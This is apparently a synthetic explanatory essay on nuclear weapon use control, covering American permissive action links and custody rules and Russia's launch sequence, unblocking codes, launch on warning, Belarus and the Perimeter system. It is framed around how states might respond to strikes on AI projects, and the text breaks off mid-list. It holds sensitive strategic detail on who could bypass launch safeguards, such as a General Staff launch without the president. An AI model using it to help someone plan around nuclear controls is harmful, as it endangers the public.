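# Nuclear use control in Russia, China, Pakistan and India, and what it says about responses to strikes on AI projects

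## How states keep their own nuclear weapons from being used without orders

Nuclear use control is the set of devices, custody rules and procedures that determine who, if anyone, can use a nuclear weapon. It has two conflicting purposes. The weapons should work when the country's leaders order their use and stay inert otherwise, even if a rogue officer or a thief gets hold of one or a bunker catches fire. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's official handbook on the arsenal, describes the standard that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and never under any other circumstances. Outsiders know the American system best because the US has declassified so many documents about it, and analysts borrow much of its vocabulary to describe Russia, China, Pakistan and India.

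An AI-related strike is a cyber or physical attack by one state meant to delay or disable another state's AI project. Strategists have published proposals for such strikes. A planner considering one against a nuclear-armed state would want to know how that state controls its weapons. A government that has just lost a data centre may not know whether the attack is over or whether its nuclear command network is next. Its use controls affect how many people and steps a launch would require and whether one could happen against the leadership's wishes, but a planner can learn much less from them about what the leadership would want to do.

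### Positive and negative control

Analysts call measures that prevent use without a valid order negative control, and measures that ensure a valid order takes effect positive control. Strengthening one can weaken the other, because every added lock, guard or countersignature can fail or take too long when a real order comes. Removing those barriers lets a battery commander fire after losing contact with the capital, but also makes it possible for that commander to fire without orders.

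The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never problem. *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* (Narang 2019) describes the dilemma in terms of what happens when the central command stops transmitting (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications). If a force fails safe, its weapons cannot be fired without word from the central command, whereas if it fails deadly, the people holding the weapons can still fire them. A state that plans to absorb a nuclear strike and then retaliate can often accept a force that fails safe. A state that counts on nuclear weapons to stop an invading army has reason to lean towards one that fails deadly, since a battlefield weapon may not deter anyone if firing it requires a working line to the capital.

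The ability to fire a nuclear weapon is often confused with the authority to fire it. A submarine crew with everything it needs on board and strict orders to wait has the ability without the authority. The physicist Zia Mian describes the aim of negative control as making a unit unable to fire without approval from above, rather than only forbidding it to (Mian, in *Commanding and Controlling Nuclear Weapons*). The Pentagon often uses "positive control" to mean secure control of the weapons, which is closer to what scholars call negative control.

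### Custody, devices and procedures

The oldest way to prevent unauthorised use is to keep warheads apart from the missiles or aircraft that deliver them. A government can give one organisation custody of the warheads, meaning physical possession of them and responsibility for them, and give another the missiles or aircraft. Analysts call a warhead mated when it is on its missile or in its bomb casing, and de-mated when it is kept apart. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a US manual, describes a version in which critical components are removed and stored separately until an emergency message authorises use. Separation needs no electronics, which makes it attractive to a state with a small budget or a young arsenal. However, the protection ends when a government wants its weapons ready in a crisis. Once the parts are together, the crews are able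 to fire unless something else prevents them.

A device can keep working after that point. The best-known one is the permissive action link (PAL), a lock in or on a weapon that blocks arming or launch until someone enters the right code. The 1996 manual also covers separate code systems on bombers and intercontinental missiles, and "command disablement", a feature that lets custodians wreck a warhead's critical parts if they are about to lose it.

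Procedures are the third way states prevent unauthorized use. Under the two-person rule, nobody may handle or launch a nuclear weapon alone. The Pentagon's version requires at least two cleared and certified people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, each able to notice if the other does something wrong. Hardware can enforce the rule. To launch the Titan II, a Cold War missile, two keys had to be turned at the same moment. The designers put the switches too far apart for one person to reach both (Wellerstein 2018, *Two-man rule*). Procedures can also require orders to arrive in sequence or by separate routes. In 1996, an American unit guarding bombs for a NATO ally could hand them over only after valid orders had arrived through both the NATO and American chains of command.

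Procedures depend on the people who carry them out, so governments screen those people. Mian reports that between 1975 and 1990 the United States disqualified 3 to 5 per cent of its already cleared nuclear personnel each year, for reasons including drink, drugs, crime and negligence. Screening does little to stop two reliable people from agreeing to break procedure, or to stop staff from routinely cutting corners to get a job done.

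### The American lock

The United States first developed PALs to keep control of the nuclear weapons it had spread across NATO countries by the early 1960s, some of them on aircraft with foreign pilots. Later histories describe inspectors finding a fully armed alert aircraft, German in some accounts and Turkish in others, guarded by one 18-year-old American sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to take off, and Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist on the visit, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

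President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted further dispersals until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified papers. On 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether assigned to American or allied forces. The attached study by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, estimated that the locks would cost about $23 million and that the work would be completed in August 1964.

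Wiesner's memo is still one of the clearest statements of what such a lock is for. He listed four possible aims, each technically harder than the one before:

1. stopping a single deranged individual;
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a tense crisis or in combat;
4. making a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that had seized it.

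He thought existing safeguards had at least partly met the first. He told Kennedy that the last "cannot be fully achieved" without further work on weapons that would destroy themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock.

The equipment was crude. Most bombs and longer-range warheads would get an electromechanical switch that needed a preset number. On bombs that could not take the switch, a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug. Wiesner also pointed out that commanders at any level could hold the numbers, and that readiness would be unchanged if the American custodial officer standing next to the weapon had them. Judging a country's control over its weapons therefore requires knowing where the codes are held, as well as whether it has permissive action links (PALs).

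Public accounts of the later models come mostly from researchers using declassified papers and officials' recollections. The first lettered type took a four-digit code (five in some accounts). Later types took six digits and locked up after too many wrong entries. The most recent type in those accounts takes twelve digits, and repeated wrong guesses disable the weapon until it goes back to the factory. Designers also moved the lock from the outside of the weapon to deep inside it, so a thief would have to take the bomb apart to reach the wiring.

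Installation went slowly. According to a former official's memoir, the defense secretary learned in 1974, during an armed conflict between two NATO members, that many tactical weapons still had no PALs, twelve years after Kennedy's order. In 1981 about half the American weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, claimed that the Air Force set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros and left them there until 1977. The Air Force has told Congress that no such code was ever used to enable a missile. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin argued in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that Blair had confused PALs with other systems for controlling use. If Blair was right about the zeros, the lock on the Minuteman missiles provided very little negative control.

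A PAL cannot stop an authorised order, because the codes go out with it. It therefore gives no protection against a leader who is mistaken, misinformed or drunk. American safeguards concentrate on preventing use before the president authorises it, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The American president needs nobody's consent to order a launch, and *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) finds that the president may do so even if every adviser in the room objects.

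A PAL will not keep a determined thief out for ever. The Pentagon's manual refers to measures that "prevent or delay" unauthorised use, and the Department of Energy's *Use Control* refers to "precluding or delaying" it. Narang writes that specialists have always acknowledged that PALs only delay. Some accounts from the 1980s claimed that even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national weapons laboratory could not set off a weapon fitted with the newest PALs without the code. That may be true of those models, but the thief could still keep the plutonium, and the claim does not extend to a foreign lock whose design no outsider has examined.

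### Who can fire, and when

Pre-delegation means that leaders give commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons. Eisenhower began it in April 1956, when he allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. In 1959, broader instructions let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they could not reach the president or had no time to. Eisenhower worried about delegating this authority and was closely involved in drafting the instructions. Bundy was more worried, and in January 1961 he warned Kennedy that a subordinate facing a large Russian military action "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative".

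Kennedy left the instructions in place. Knight-Boyle recounts from declassified papers that, until 1968, standing orders also provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, apparently regardless of which country had attacked. Lyndon Johnson changed this on the unanimous advice of his advisers. The last formal pre-delegation seems to have ended in 1992. Crews of missile submarines that lost contact kept some physical ability to launch until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting coded controls to their missiles.

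Launch on warning means launching after sensors report an attack but before any warhead explodes. It is meant to keep a state from losing its missiles in the attack, whereas pre-delegation guards against the loss of its leader. The top leadership still decides whether to launch, but has only minutes to do so. American satellites detect a launch almost at once, while ground radars may need about ten minutes to detect the missiles in flight, and Knight-Boyle notes that a president under that pressure might order a strike before the radars had confirmed anything. Launch on warning is also hard to combine with separate storage, since nobody can fire a warhead within ten minutes if it is still in a depot.

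Feaver placed nuclear command systems on a spectrum from assertive control, where the political leadership keeps the ability to fire, to delegative control, where commanders lower down have it. Reliable data on the newer nuclear states were scarce when he published *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* in the winter of 1992–93, so he had little choice but to work by deduction. He deduced that strong civilian control over the army would lead to more delegation, presumably because civilians would trust their officers. Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, tested this against India and Pakistan and found the reverse. Two countries are a small sample, but the result is a reason to be wary of filling gaps in the evidence with theory.

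Narang objects that the two labels treat a state's control over its weapons as fixed. Every nuclear state must at some point give its forces the ability to fire, so he asks when it removes its negative controls, whether in peacetime, early in a crisis, in the middle of a war or very late. States that delegate in peacetime may be very confident in their procedures, or so afraid of losing contact with their forces that they accept the risk of unauthorized use. States that wait until late accept the risk that the order never gets through. A country can also do both, keeping its land missiles locked while a submarine at sea carries everything it needs to fire.

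Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, turned the question of timing into three types.

| Type of control | When commanders gain the ability to fire | Typical custody | Typical locks | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative | In peacetime | Warheads mated | Few or none | Accident, or a launch nobody ordered |
| Conditional | Early in a crisis | Parts stored close together | Modest, and possible to bypass | Getting ready looks like preparing to attack, while political oversight weakens |
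| Assertive | Late in a crisis | Parts dispersed and de-mated | Extensive | A first strike may prevent retaliation |

The features in the table's columns do not always occur together. Narang counts the United States among the states that delegate in peacetime, yet it has some of the most elaborate locks in the world. Still, the middle row shows why an accurate description of a country's peacetime arrangements can be badly misleading about the second week of a crisis.

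### What outsiders can know

Almost nobody outside these command systems has seen one operate under strain. Narang concedes that analysts mostly infer a state's command arrangements from its broader nuclear strategy, and he counts his own book among the worst examples. The evidence varies in strength, and the ranking below reflects only how well it shows whether the people holding a weapon could have used it without orders.

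Accounts by participants come first as evidence, because an officer who held the keys can describe what crews really did, including the shortcuts. Mian cites a study of command organisations which found that such shortcuts are usually oral and informal, so outsiders can see them only in a crisis or a war. But participants forget and have reputations to protect, and their knowledge is often decades old by the time they publish. Their accounts are much stronger when a document from the time supports them.

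Official texts rank next as evidence. A law, a doctrine or a declassified order can establish who holds authority and what a government decided to do. Kennedy's memorandum is excellent evidence of a decision but poor evidence of what was installed on the bombs in 1974. Texts written for publication are more suspect than internal ones, because a government has every reason to advertise that its arsenal is safe and will work.

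Foreign intelligence can reveal current practices that a state hides, which the first two kinds of evidence seldom do. But the public usually gets an intelligence agency's conclusion without the evidence behind it, and the agency's government may have an interest in the answer. Anyone who can afford satellite images can check them, and they are the best evidence of where depots, bunkers and missile bases are today. They rank low on this question only because they cannot show a code, an order or who is entitled to give it.

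The last kind of evidence is inference from a state's strategy, its budget, its history of coups or what another country did in a similar position. Sometimes there is no other evidence. The American record suggests how much inference can miss. The first documentary proof that presidents had pre-delegated authority to use nuclear weapons became public in 1998, about four decades after Eisenhower signed the instructions.

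## Russia's launch procedure and the General Staff's unblocking codes

Russia keeps its long-range land-based missiles ready to fire, with the warheads already on them, so it relies on codes and on commands that have to arrive in the right order to prevent an unauthorised launch. The president can permit a launch, but by most accounts the General Staff, the central planning and command body of the armed forces, holds the codes that let the missiles fire.

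Moscow has published very little about its launch procedure or unblocking codes. Outsiders' knowledge comes mostly from three people. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on command systems, published a book about them in 2003. Gennady Khromov, a Soviet defence-industry official, gave interviews after the Cold War. The third is Bruce Blair, the former American missile officer who made the claim about the eight zeros. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by the physicist Pavel Podvig, bases its description of the command system mainly on Blair, with additions from Yarynich and a defence magazine. According to a note in the chapter, almost no information about the system was available. Two accounts that agree may therefore rely on the same person. These sources mostly describe Soviet practice, or Russian practice in the 1990s.

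### From depots to silos

The first Soviet bombs had little need for locks because they were stored as components that only specialised crews could assemble. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that for roughly the first decade the industry that built the weapons also stored, assembled and delivered them. Releasing one to the military apparently required a joint decision by the political and military leadership. In 1958 the defence ministry's new 12th Main Directorate took over this work, and it still handles Russia's warheads.

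The routine changed little at first. The directorate's units guarded the warheads in their own depots while the early missiles stood on duty without them. If ordered, the units would have moved the warheads from storage to a designated point and fitted them to missiles or loaded them onto aircraft. Ships' crews, however, took custody of their nuclear torpedoes and missiles once the weapons were aboard. Orders travelled by ordinary military cable or radio and carried an authorisation code, which the receiving unit checked against one the General Staff had issued beforehand. The code showed that the order was genuine but did not unlock the weapons, which had no equivalent of the American PAL until much later.

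This arrangement ended in the second half of the 1960s, when the Soviet Union began to deploy large numbers of silo-based intercontinental missiles that could stay at high readiness. Once a missile was fueled in its silo, the nuclear-handling unit fitted the warhead and transferred custody of the armed weapon to the missile crew. The crew then had everything it needed to launch except the order, which still came over the general-purpose military network. Podvig finds that Soviet planners had given this problem little thought and assumed that a crisis would leave them time to send orders and, if necessary, delegate the authority to launch.

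In a dispute that became known as the "small civil war", rival Soviet design bureaus wanted different missiles, each suited to a different idea of nuclear war. The government set up a high-level commission to settle it, and the commission recommended that the Soviet Union plan to absorb an attack and then retaliate. That required hardened silos and a command system that could transmit a launch order during a nuclear attack without ever issuing one by accident. The designers studied, among other things, how many people should take part in the decision. They aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

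Podvig's source for the asteroid criterion is a 2002 interview with Khromov, so the criterion is one man's recollection of a design goal from about three decades earlier. Podvig cites no calculation showing that the system met that goal. Engineers can estimate how often a relay fails or a random number matches a code, but the chance that several senior officers agree to break the rules is much harder to estimate, and that possibility has worried outsiders most.

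### From alarm to launch order

The central feature of the design, in Podvig's account, is that the launch system is disconnected in normal times. Missile units physically cannot carry out a launch order, even a genuine one, until the leadership has sent the preliminary command. After a warning of attack, the sequence would run roughly like this:

1. Satellites or radars detect what look like missile launches. The early-warning system grades the alarm (examples are "a single target", "a group of targets" and "a massive launch"). Officers at the early-warning and air-defence command posts may have to assess it before it reaches the General Staff, although the largest alarms may go up the chain automatically.
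2. The duty officer at the General Staff's command centre contacts the leadership over Kavkaz, a secure network that brings the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff into a conference call.
3. If they agree on what to do, they send the preliminary command from their Cheget terminals, the "nuclear briefcases". This connects the launch system so that a launch order can pass through it.
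4. The General Staff waits for confirmation of the attack. Podvig writes that the designers expected this to come, typically, from the detection of nuclear explosions on the country's territory.
5. The leadership decides whether to retaliate. If it does, the General Staff's central command post sends out the launch order with the unblocking codes.

Outsiders don't know for certain who has to be on the conference call. Podvig thinks the Soviet general secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone, whereas the American president can. Ryabikhin (2019) is more definite about Russia, writing in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* that permission counts only when the command posts of the missile forces receive a code from at least two of the three briefcases. Ryabikhin served in the Soviet air force and later worked at Russian research institutes, but he gives no source for the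 rule.

Writers use the names of the equipment differently. Ryabikhin calls the whole automated command system Kazbek and describes Cheget as its portable terminal. The 2001 chapter uses Kazbek for the link between the leaders' offices, which Podvig's later paper calls Kavkaz. The chapter also mentions Krokus, a terminal that shows senior officers the scale of a possible attack and where the warheads would land.

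Sending the preliminary command doesn't commit anyone to a launch, so Podvig thinks the threshold for sending it is not prohibitively high. Leaders facing an unclear alarm can use their few minutes to make retaliation possible and postpone the decision to launch. According to the 2001 chapter, the supreme commander (the president, in today's Russia) could also send the command in a crisis without an alarm, while the forces were dispersing mobile missiles and sending submarines to sea. Once the command is sent, one of the main negative controls is off. The command also allows a reserve command post to order a launch if it has lost contact with the leadership and detected nuclear explosions on national territory. The Perimeter system supports this provision.

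According to the chapter, the launch order contains a unique code to prove its authenticity, a code for the chosen mode of operation, and the unblocking codes ("release codes" in the chapter). The General Staff sends the order down the chain of command and over numerous backup channels to the missile launchers, and to relay stations that pass it on to submarines and bombers.

It is hard to say how much of this still holds. Ryabikhin reports that in December 2014 Russia opened a new national command centre, with a separate section for the strategic nuclear forces, to replace the General Staff headquarters that had served for fifty years. Russia has also introduced newer command equipment along with its Yars missiles. Podvig says today's procedure may differ in some respects from the Soviet one, but he expects the basic operations to be the same because he thinks the geography and the reasoning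 behind them are the same.

### The "missile attack" signal

The 2001 chapter describes a further barrier in the Soviet system. The supreme commander could give the launch order and release the codes only after the early-warning system had transmitted a "missile attack" signal. The signal normally required satellites to detect the launches and radars to confirm them by tracking the missiles. Because the satellites could not see every place from which an enemy might fire, the radars could also generate the signal alone, probably under stricter criteria and after tracking the targets for longer. According to the chapter, the designers probably required the signal to rule out a launch ordered in error.

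Before a first strike, there are no incoming missiles to detect, so the early-warning system produces no signal and the launch order stays blocked. Someone at the central command post would have to make the signal by hand, in effect raising a deliberate false alarm, and both the supreme commander and the defence minister would have to order it. The chapter presents this as a way of preventing the supreme commander from starting a nuclear war alone.

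The launch procedure restrains the president more than it restrains the military. People working under General Staff officers would produce the signal at a General Staff command post, and outsiders do not know whether any equipment there would stop them from producing it without the two orders.

A cyberattack on an AI data centre, or a saboteur's bomb there, involves no ballistic missiles and so should produce no "missile attack" signal. If the rule still applies, Russian leaders who wanted to answer such an attack with strategic nuclear weapons would have to use the manual route, with at least two of them giving the order. This is an inference from a description of Soviet equipment, and the chapter offers little support for the rule. Podvig's 2025 account has confirmation of nuclear explosions at the stage where the chapter has the signal. Both could be right if the signal was a technical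 condition for launching and the leadership was supposed to wait for the explosions, but neither text establishes whether this was the case.

### Who holds the codes

*Whose Nuclear Button?*, a 1992 Moscow Times article, distinguishes "authorizing" codes from "enabling" codes. A leader sends authorizing codes from the briefcase to tell the General Staff that it may launch. Enabling codes, another name for the unblocking codes, go into the control systems, in some cases at the launch site, and allow the missiles to fire. The president's briefcase does not contain them. The article compares authorizing codes to legal ownership and enabling codes to physical possession.

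In *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, a paper for a US commission on missile threats in the late 1990s, Blair writes that the military holds both kinds of code. Launch crews normally need the unblocking codes from the General Staff before they can fire. Blair describes two ways the General Staff can launch once it has permission. It can send the codes to the commanders of individual weapons, who then carry out the launch, much as the United States would. Or it can fire land-based missiles by remote control from its war rooms near Moscow or from other posts, including those at Chekhov and Penza, without any action by the crews.

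The choice of route affects negative control. When codes go to the crews, dozens of officers have to act, and some of them might query or refuse a strange order. A remote launch bypasses those officers and leaves only the safeguards at the top. Ryabikhin reports that a command system due to enter service after 2016 would transmit orders directly to the launchers, which is some evidence that Russia has kept developing this option.

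Blair also relayed a warning from the Central Intelligence Agency that the unblocking codes might have spread fairly widely among alternative command centres, and that some submarine crews might be able to launch by themselves. He was writing when the Russian military was in its worst state since the Soviet collapse. Thieves were digging up communications cables for the metal, and the institute that designed the missile forces' command systems had gone on strike over unpaid wages. The warning is second-hand foreign intelligence about conditions that no longer exist, but it is a useful reminder that codes described as held by the General Staff may be kept in quite a few places.

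Blair writes that in the early 1980s the Soviet Union developed and tested a link that would have let the top political leaders fire part of the land-based missile force by push button, bypassing the General Staff. The aim was to save a few minutes if the United States attacked the leadership with missiles based in Europe. The link would have been unnecessary if the ordinary system had already let the politicians bypass the General Staff.

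### Can the General Staff launch without political permission?

Blair argues that the General Staff can start a missile attack "with or without the permission of political authorities" because it has direct access to the unblocking and authorisation codes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* makes the same claim in almost the same words, so it should not count as independent evidence. The Moscow Times offers better support, citing Valentin Stepankov, the Russian prosecutor who investigated the August 1991 coup. He concluded from officers' testimony that the nuclear briefcase was not essential for a launch. An unnamed Western analyst told the newspaper that most of the systems could be physically enabled without authorisation.

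Podvig disagrees with Blair about the preliminary command. He writes that in a crisis the General Staff can probably bring the forces and command centres to higher readiness by itself, but that the preliminary command "positively requires" authorisation from the national command authority, meaning the top leadership. If he is right, generals who held the unblocking codes would have no working channel for sending them without that authorisation. Podvig relies here on Yarynich, who knew the system from the inside. Blair's paper does not explain how the General Staff would get past the preliminary command.

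The disagreement is about what the authorisation physically consists of. If the briefcases send something that the General Staff does not have and its equipment cannot work without, the other codes are not enough for a launch. If they send a message that officers at the command post could imitate or ignore, the preliminary command is a rule that the General Staff could stop following. No public source describes the equipment well enough to tell which is the case.

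"Political permission" is also ambiguous, because two of the three briefcases belong to the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Under Ryabikhin's rule, those two could give valid permission without the president. Blair's wording is looser still, since he writes that the General Staff receives permission from the president, the minister "or" the chief of the General Staff. Both versions fit the prosecutor's finding about 1991, when the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff kept their briefcases while the plotters cut off Gorbachev's. Podvig's requirement for national authority does not rule out permission without the president either, because he counts the same three people among the likely participants in the call.

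Paragraph 20 of Russia's current doctrine, published in English by the Foreign Ministry as *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), gives the president the decision to use nuclear weapons. The defence ministry plans and carries out the military side through the General Staff. These rules establish who may order a launch, but not who is able to carry one out. The available evidence suggests that a launch by a rogue officer or a single command post is very unlikely. But it looks possible that the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff could together launch against the president's wishes, and an outside planner would be unwise to assume that the codes rule this out.

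### Launch on warning

Blair and Podvig also disagree about whether Russia would fire before any warhead had landed. Blair thought Russia relied on launch on warning even more heavily than the United States did. He began by arguing that little of the Russian force would survive an attack. In the late 1990s the navy typically kept only two of its 26 missile submarines at sea. One or two regiments of truck-mounted missiles were in the field, while about forty more, with nine missiles each, kept their trucks in garages. Blair wrote that the General Staff evidently feared having perhaps only tens of weapons left to respond with if it waited.

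Because American, British and French submarines patrolled about 2,000 miles from Moscow, the Russian procedure had to get from detection to lift-off in under 15 minutes, with the president deciding within the first ten. Blair reported that the military regularly practised this. Russian crews on submarines tied up at the pier had shown that they could fire within 9 to 15 minutes of receiving the order.

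Podvig's case for a slower system is mainly historical. Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. During the 1970s, American missiles were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, so the Soviet Union could expect many of its missiles to survive. A quick launch would also have been difficult because the Soviet Union had no radars far beyond its borders, so its radars would detect incoming missiles too late for the leadership to make a decision. Satellites did not help much, giving only about a minute more warning than the radars by Ryabikhin's estimate.

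In the early 1980s the Soviet Union moved towards a faster response, which analysts call launch from under attack. It hardened its forces so that a missile could take off even after warheads had hit neighbouring silos. The launch order would still have come only after the first nuclear explosions, but missiles could have launched while the rest of the attack was arriving. This is easy to confuse with launch on warning, and the Russian term for it, *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, is often translated that way.

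Podvig's own publications show the confusion. The 2001 chapter calls a "launch-on-warning strike" the main option in Soviet doctrine, but then explains that the decision to launch would come only in response to a nuclear strike on the country. In *Reducing Accidental Launch Risk* (2006), Podvig wrote that both superpowers had apparently judged that the benefits of a launch-on-warning option outweighed its risks. He has since revised his view, relying on Khromov and Yarynich. If he is now right that the system waits for explosions, the worst likely result of a false alarm like those of 1983 and 1995 was a preliminary command.

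Blair and Podvig draw opposite conclusions from similar facts about how much of the force would survive a first strike. Blair thought that nearly all of it would be lost if it waited, which created pressure to "use or lose" it. Podvig points to a Soviet document which suggests that the military expected only about 15 per cent of its mobile launchers to survive, and thought those could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A government that considered 80 targets sufficient would have little reason to hurry, but Blair believed that the General Staff of the 1990s had come to want to save most of its force, which gave it a strong reason to launch early. Podvig accepts that the Soviet system technically permitted launch on warning, though he thinks that using this option would have been extremely risky.

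Not all Russian specialists agree with Podvig. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, saw no reason to believe that either Russia or the United States had discarded the option, and he urged both countries' presidents to give it up (Dvorkin 2015). His judgement is well informed and covers the post-Soviet period, which Khromov's recollections do not.

Russia's official texts have since moved closer to Blair's picture. The June 2020 doctrine listed "reliable data on a launch of ballistic missiles" among the conditions for possible nuclear use, as the Arms Control Association's *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy* notes. Putin announced on 25 September 2024 that he would expand these conditions. The version he approved that November kept the clause on ballistic missiles and added "reliable data on the massive launch (take-off)" of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones and other aerial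 weapons, provided that they also cross the Russian border. Neither clause requires the incoming weapons to be nuclear or to have exploded.

Podvig agrees that the wording clearly points to the possibility of a launch based on warning data alone. He adds that Moscow may have published it to make attackers less certain of its response, and that it does not show that Russia prefers to launch on warning. The text describes conditions that "enable the possibility" of nuclear use, which permits a launch but does not commit Russia to one. The 2024 addition covers aircraft, drones and cruise missiles, most of which take far longer to arrive than ballistic missiles, so it would seldom force a decision within ten minutes.

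The Soviet record supports Podvig fairly well, though it rests on few witnesses. Today, Russia's official text allows launch on warning, and outsiders cannot see how its command system is set. An attacker would take a serious risk by assuming that Russia would wait for the first explosion.

### Shorter-range weapons and Belarus

Russia still uses the old depot system for its non-strategic weapons, the shorter-range bombs and warheads meant for a regional war. Podvig writes that none of them is deployed and that Russia keeps them apart from their delivery systems. In normal times they leave storage only for routine transport between sites, historically mostly by rail. He connects this practice with an expectation that nuclear war would come only after a long crisis or a conventional war, leaving time to bring the warheads out.

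Outsiders cannot count the warheads in these depots, and their estimates of the long-range force have also become less exact. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2024) report that Russia has given the United States no data under the New START arms treaty since September 2022, so analysts now rely more on news reports, industry publications and official videos.

Belarus is the hardest case. Moscow says Russian tactical nuclear weapons are already there. In June 2026 the Russian foreign ministry described them as covering the western borders of the two countries' Union State, according to AiF's *МИД* (2026), a Russian newspaper report. Four days later, 24 Канал's *У НАТО відповіли, чи є російська ядерна зброя на території Білорусі* (2026), a Ukrainian report on NATO's view, found no confirmation that Russia had carried out its plans to place nuclear weapons in the country. The two outlets are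 from countries at war with each other, and neither report offers physical evidence.

Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, describes how researchers used satellite images to identify a former airfield at Krichev, five kilometres from the Russian border, as the likely base for the Oreshnik, a missile that can carry up to six nuclear warheads. A Reuters journalist then obtained confirmation of the site. Locating the launchers' base does not show where the warheads are, because the Oreshnik can also carry non-nuclear payloads. The one that Russia fired at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024 released inert projectiles.

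The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *In The Latest Russia-Belarus Non-Strategic Nuclear Exercise, Putin and Lukashenka Show Teeth* (2026) describes mock deliveries of nuclear warheads to field units during a Russian and Belarusian exercise in May 2026. Units that already held their warheads would not need to rehearse a delivery, so the exercise fits Russia's usual practice of bringing warheads to the launchers late. This is weak evidence about custody, because both governments staged the exercise partly for an audience. The institute's *Lida Shuffle* (2026) describes the drills as what the two countries "claimed were nuclear exercises". They involved about nine kinds of weapon, from the Su-25 attack aircraft to missile submarines.

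Russia's 2024 doctrine gives Belarus no part in deciding whether to use any nuclear weapons stored there. One of its principles is centralised command over the use of nuclear weapons, "including those located outside the territory of the Russian Federation". A Belarusian pilot might fly the aircraft, but formally the order would have to come from the Russian president.

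## Perimeter, the Soviet system for launching after the leadership is destroyed

If nobody can fire without codes from Moscow, an enemy might prevent retaliation by destroying Moscow first. Tight negative control makes this problem worse, because the fewer people who can release the weapons, the more an attacker gains by killing them. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a network of bunkers, detectors, radio transmitters and rockets, to carry a launch order to the missiles after the leadership was dead. Western writers usually call it the Dead Hand, although that name also covers a fully automatic system that Soviet officials apparently discussed and rejected.

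Soviet specialists also doubted that an order would get through even if someone survived to give it. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) collects interviews with Soviet officials and engineers, among them A. S. Kalashnikov, a missile tester who had sat on the defence ministry's military-technical committee. Kalashnikov called communications the Soviet "Achilles' Heel". He had told the General Staff that the United States had eight fully protected command centres and the Soviet Union had none, and he said that a single military cable linked Moscow with the Far East. He calculated that the Soviet Union could have launched only 2 per cent of its missiles after an all-out attack. Two research institutes had put the figure at 6 and 10 per cent. Kalashnikov had argued for better warning and communications against officials who resisted them, so he was not a neutral witness, but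 even at 10 per cent, most of the arsenal could not have been launched.

Yarynich, the Soviet command-systems officer, worked on the remedy. David Hoffman, a journalist who knew him, writes in West Hawaii Today (2012) that Yarynich spent ten days in November 1983 in a waterlogged tunnel inside a mountain in the Urals, trying to get a radio signal out of a command post that crews were still blasting from the rock. He succeeded, and the next year he was assigned to fix Perimeter, which was partly automatic and not working properly. The system went on combat duty in 1985.

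### Rockets that broadcast the launch order

The most unusual part of Perimeter is the command rocket, a missile that carries a radio transmitter in place of a warhead. After a Perimeter command post gives the order, the rockets fly over the missile fields. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, they broadcast the launch order and the authorisation codes for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their crews, even if an attack has cut every other communication link to the silo. Submarines and bombers can probably receive the signal too. The Soviet Union made the rockets by modifying the missiles known in the West as the SS-17 and SS-20, and later versions used the SS-25.

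*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes the launch sequence in a test on 13 November 1984. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff sent a message to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station passed a launch order to an SS-20 command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to an SS-18 in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew towards a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked the two missiles, launched 40 minutes apart, and the test seemed unremarkable. Blair later learned how the launches were connected from Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated key details.

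The General Staff's message, which Blair calls a "fail deadly" message, contained part of the unblocking codes. It allowed the radio station to fire missiles by itself if the station lost contact with the General Staff and its instruments detected nuclear explosions nearby.

The test showed that a rocket could launch a missile without any action by the missile's crew. Whether the rocket itself could be launched automatically is a separate question, and Podvig thinks Blair's writing confuses the two. In the comments under the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), Podvig agreed that individual missiles could launch without their local crews, but said this had little or nothing to do with an automatic response.

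### The conditions for a launch

The 2001 chapter and Podvig's 2025 account together give this sequence:

1. The leadership authorises the reserve command post in advance, probably when it sends the preliminary command.
2. Equipment confirms that the post has lost contact with the supreme commander. In Podvig's account, the post must also establish that the General Staff's central command post is gone.
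3. Detectors record nuclear explosions on national territory, from seismic signals and other effects.
4. The reserve post orders the launch, using authorising codes of its own. The command rockets can carry the order if other channels are down.

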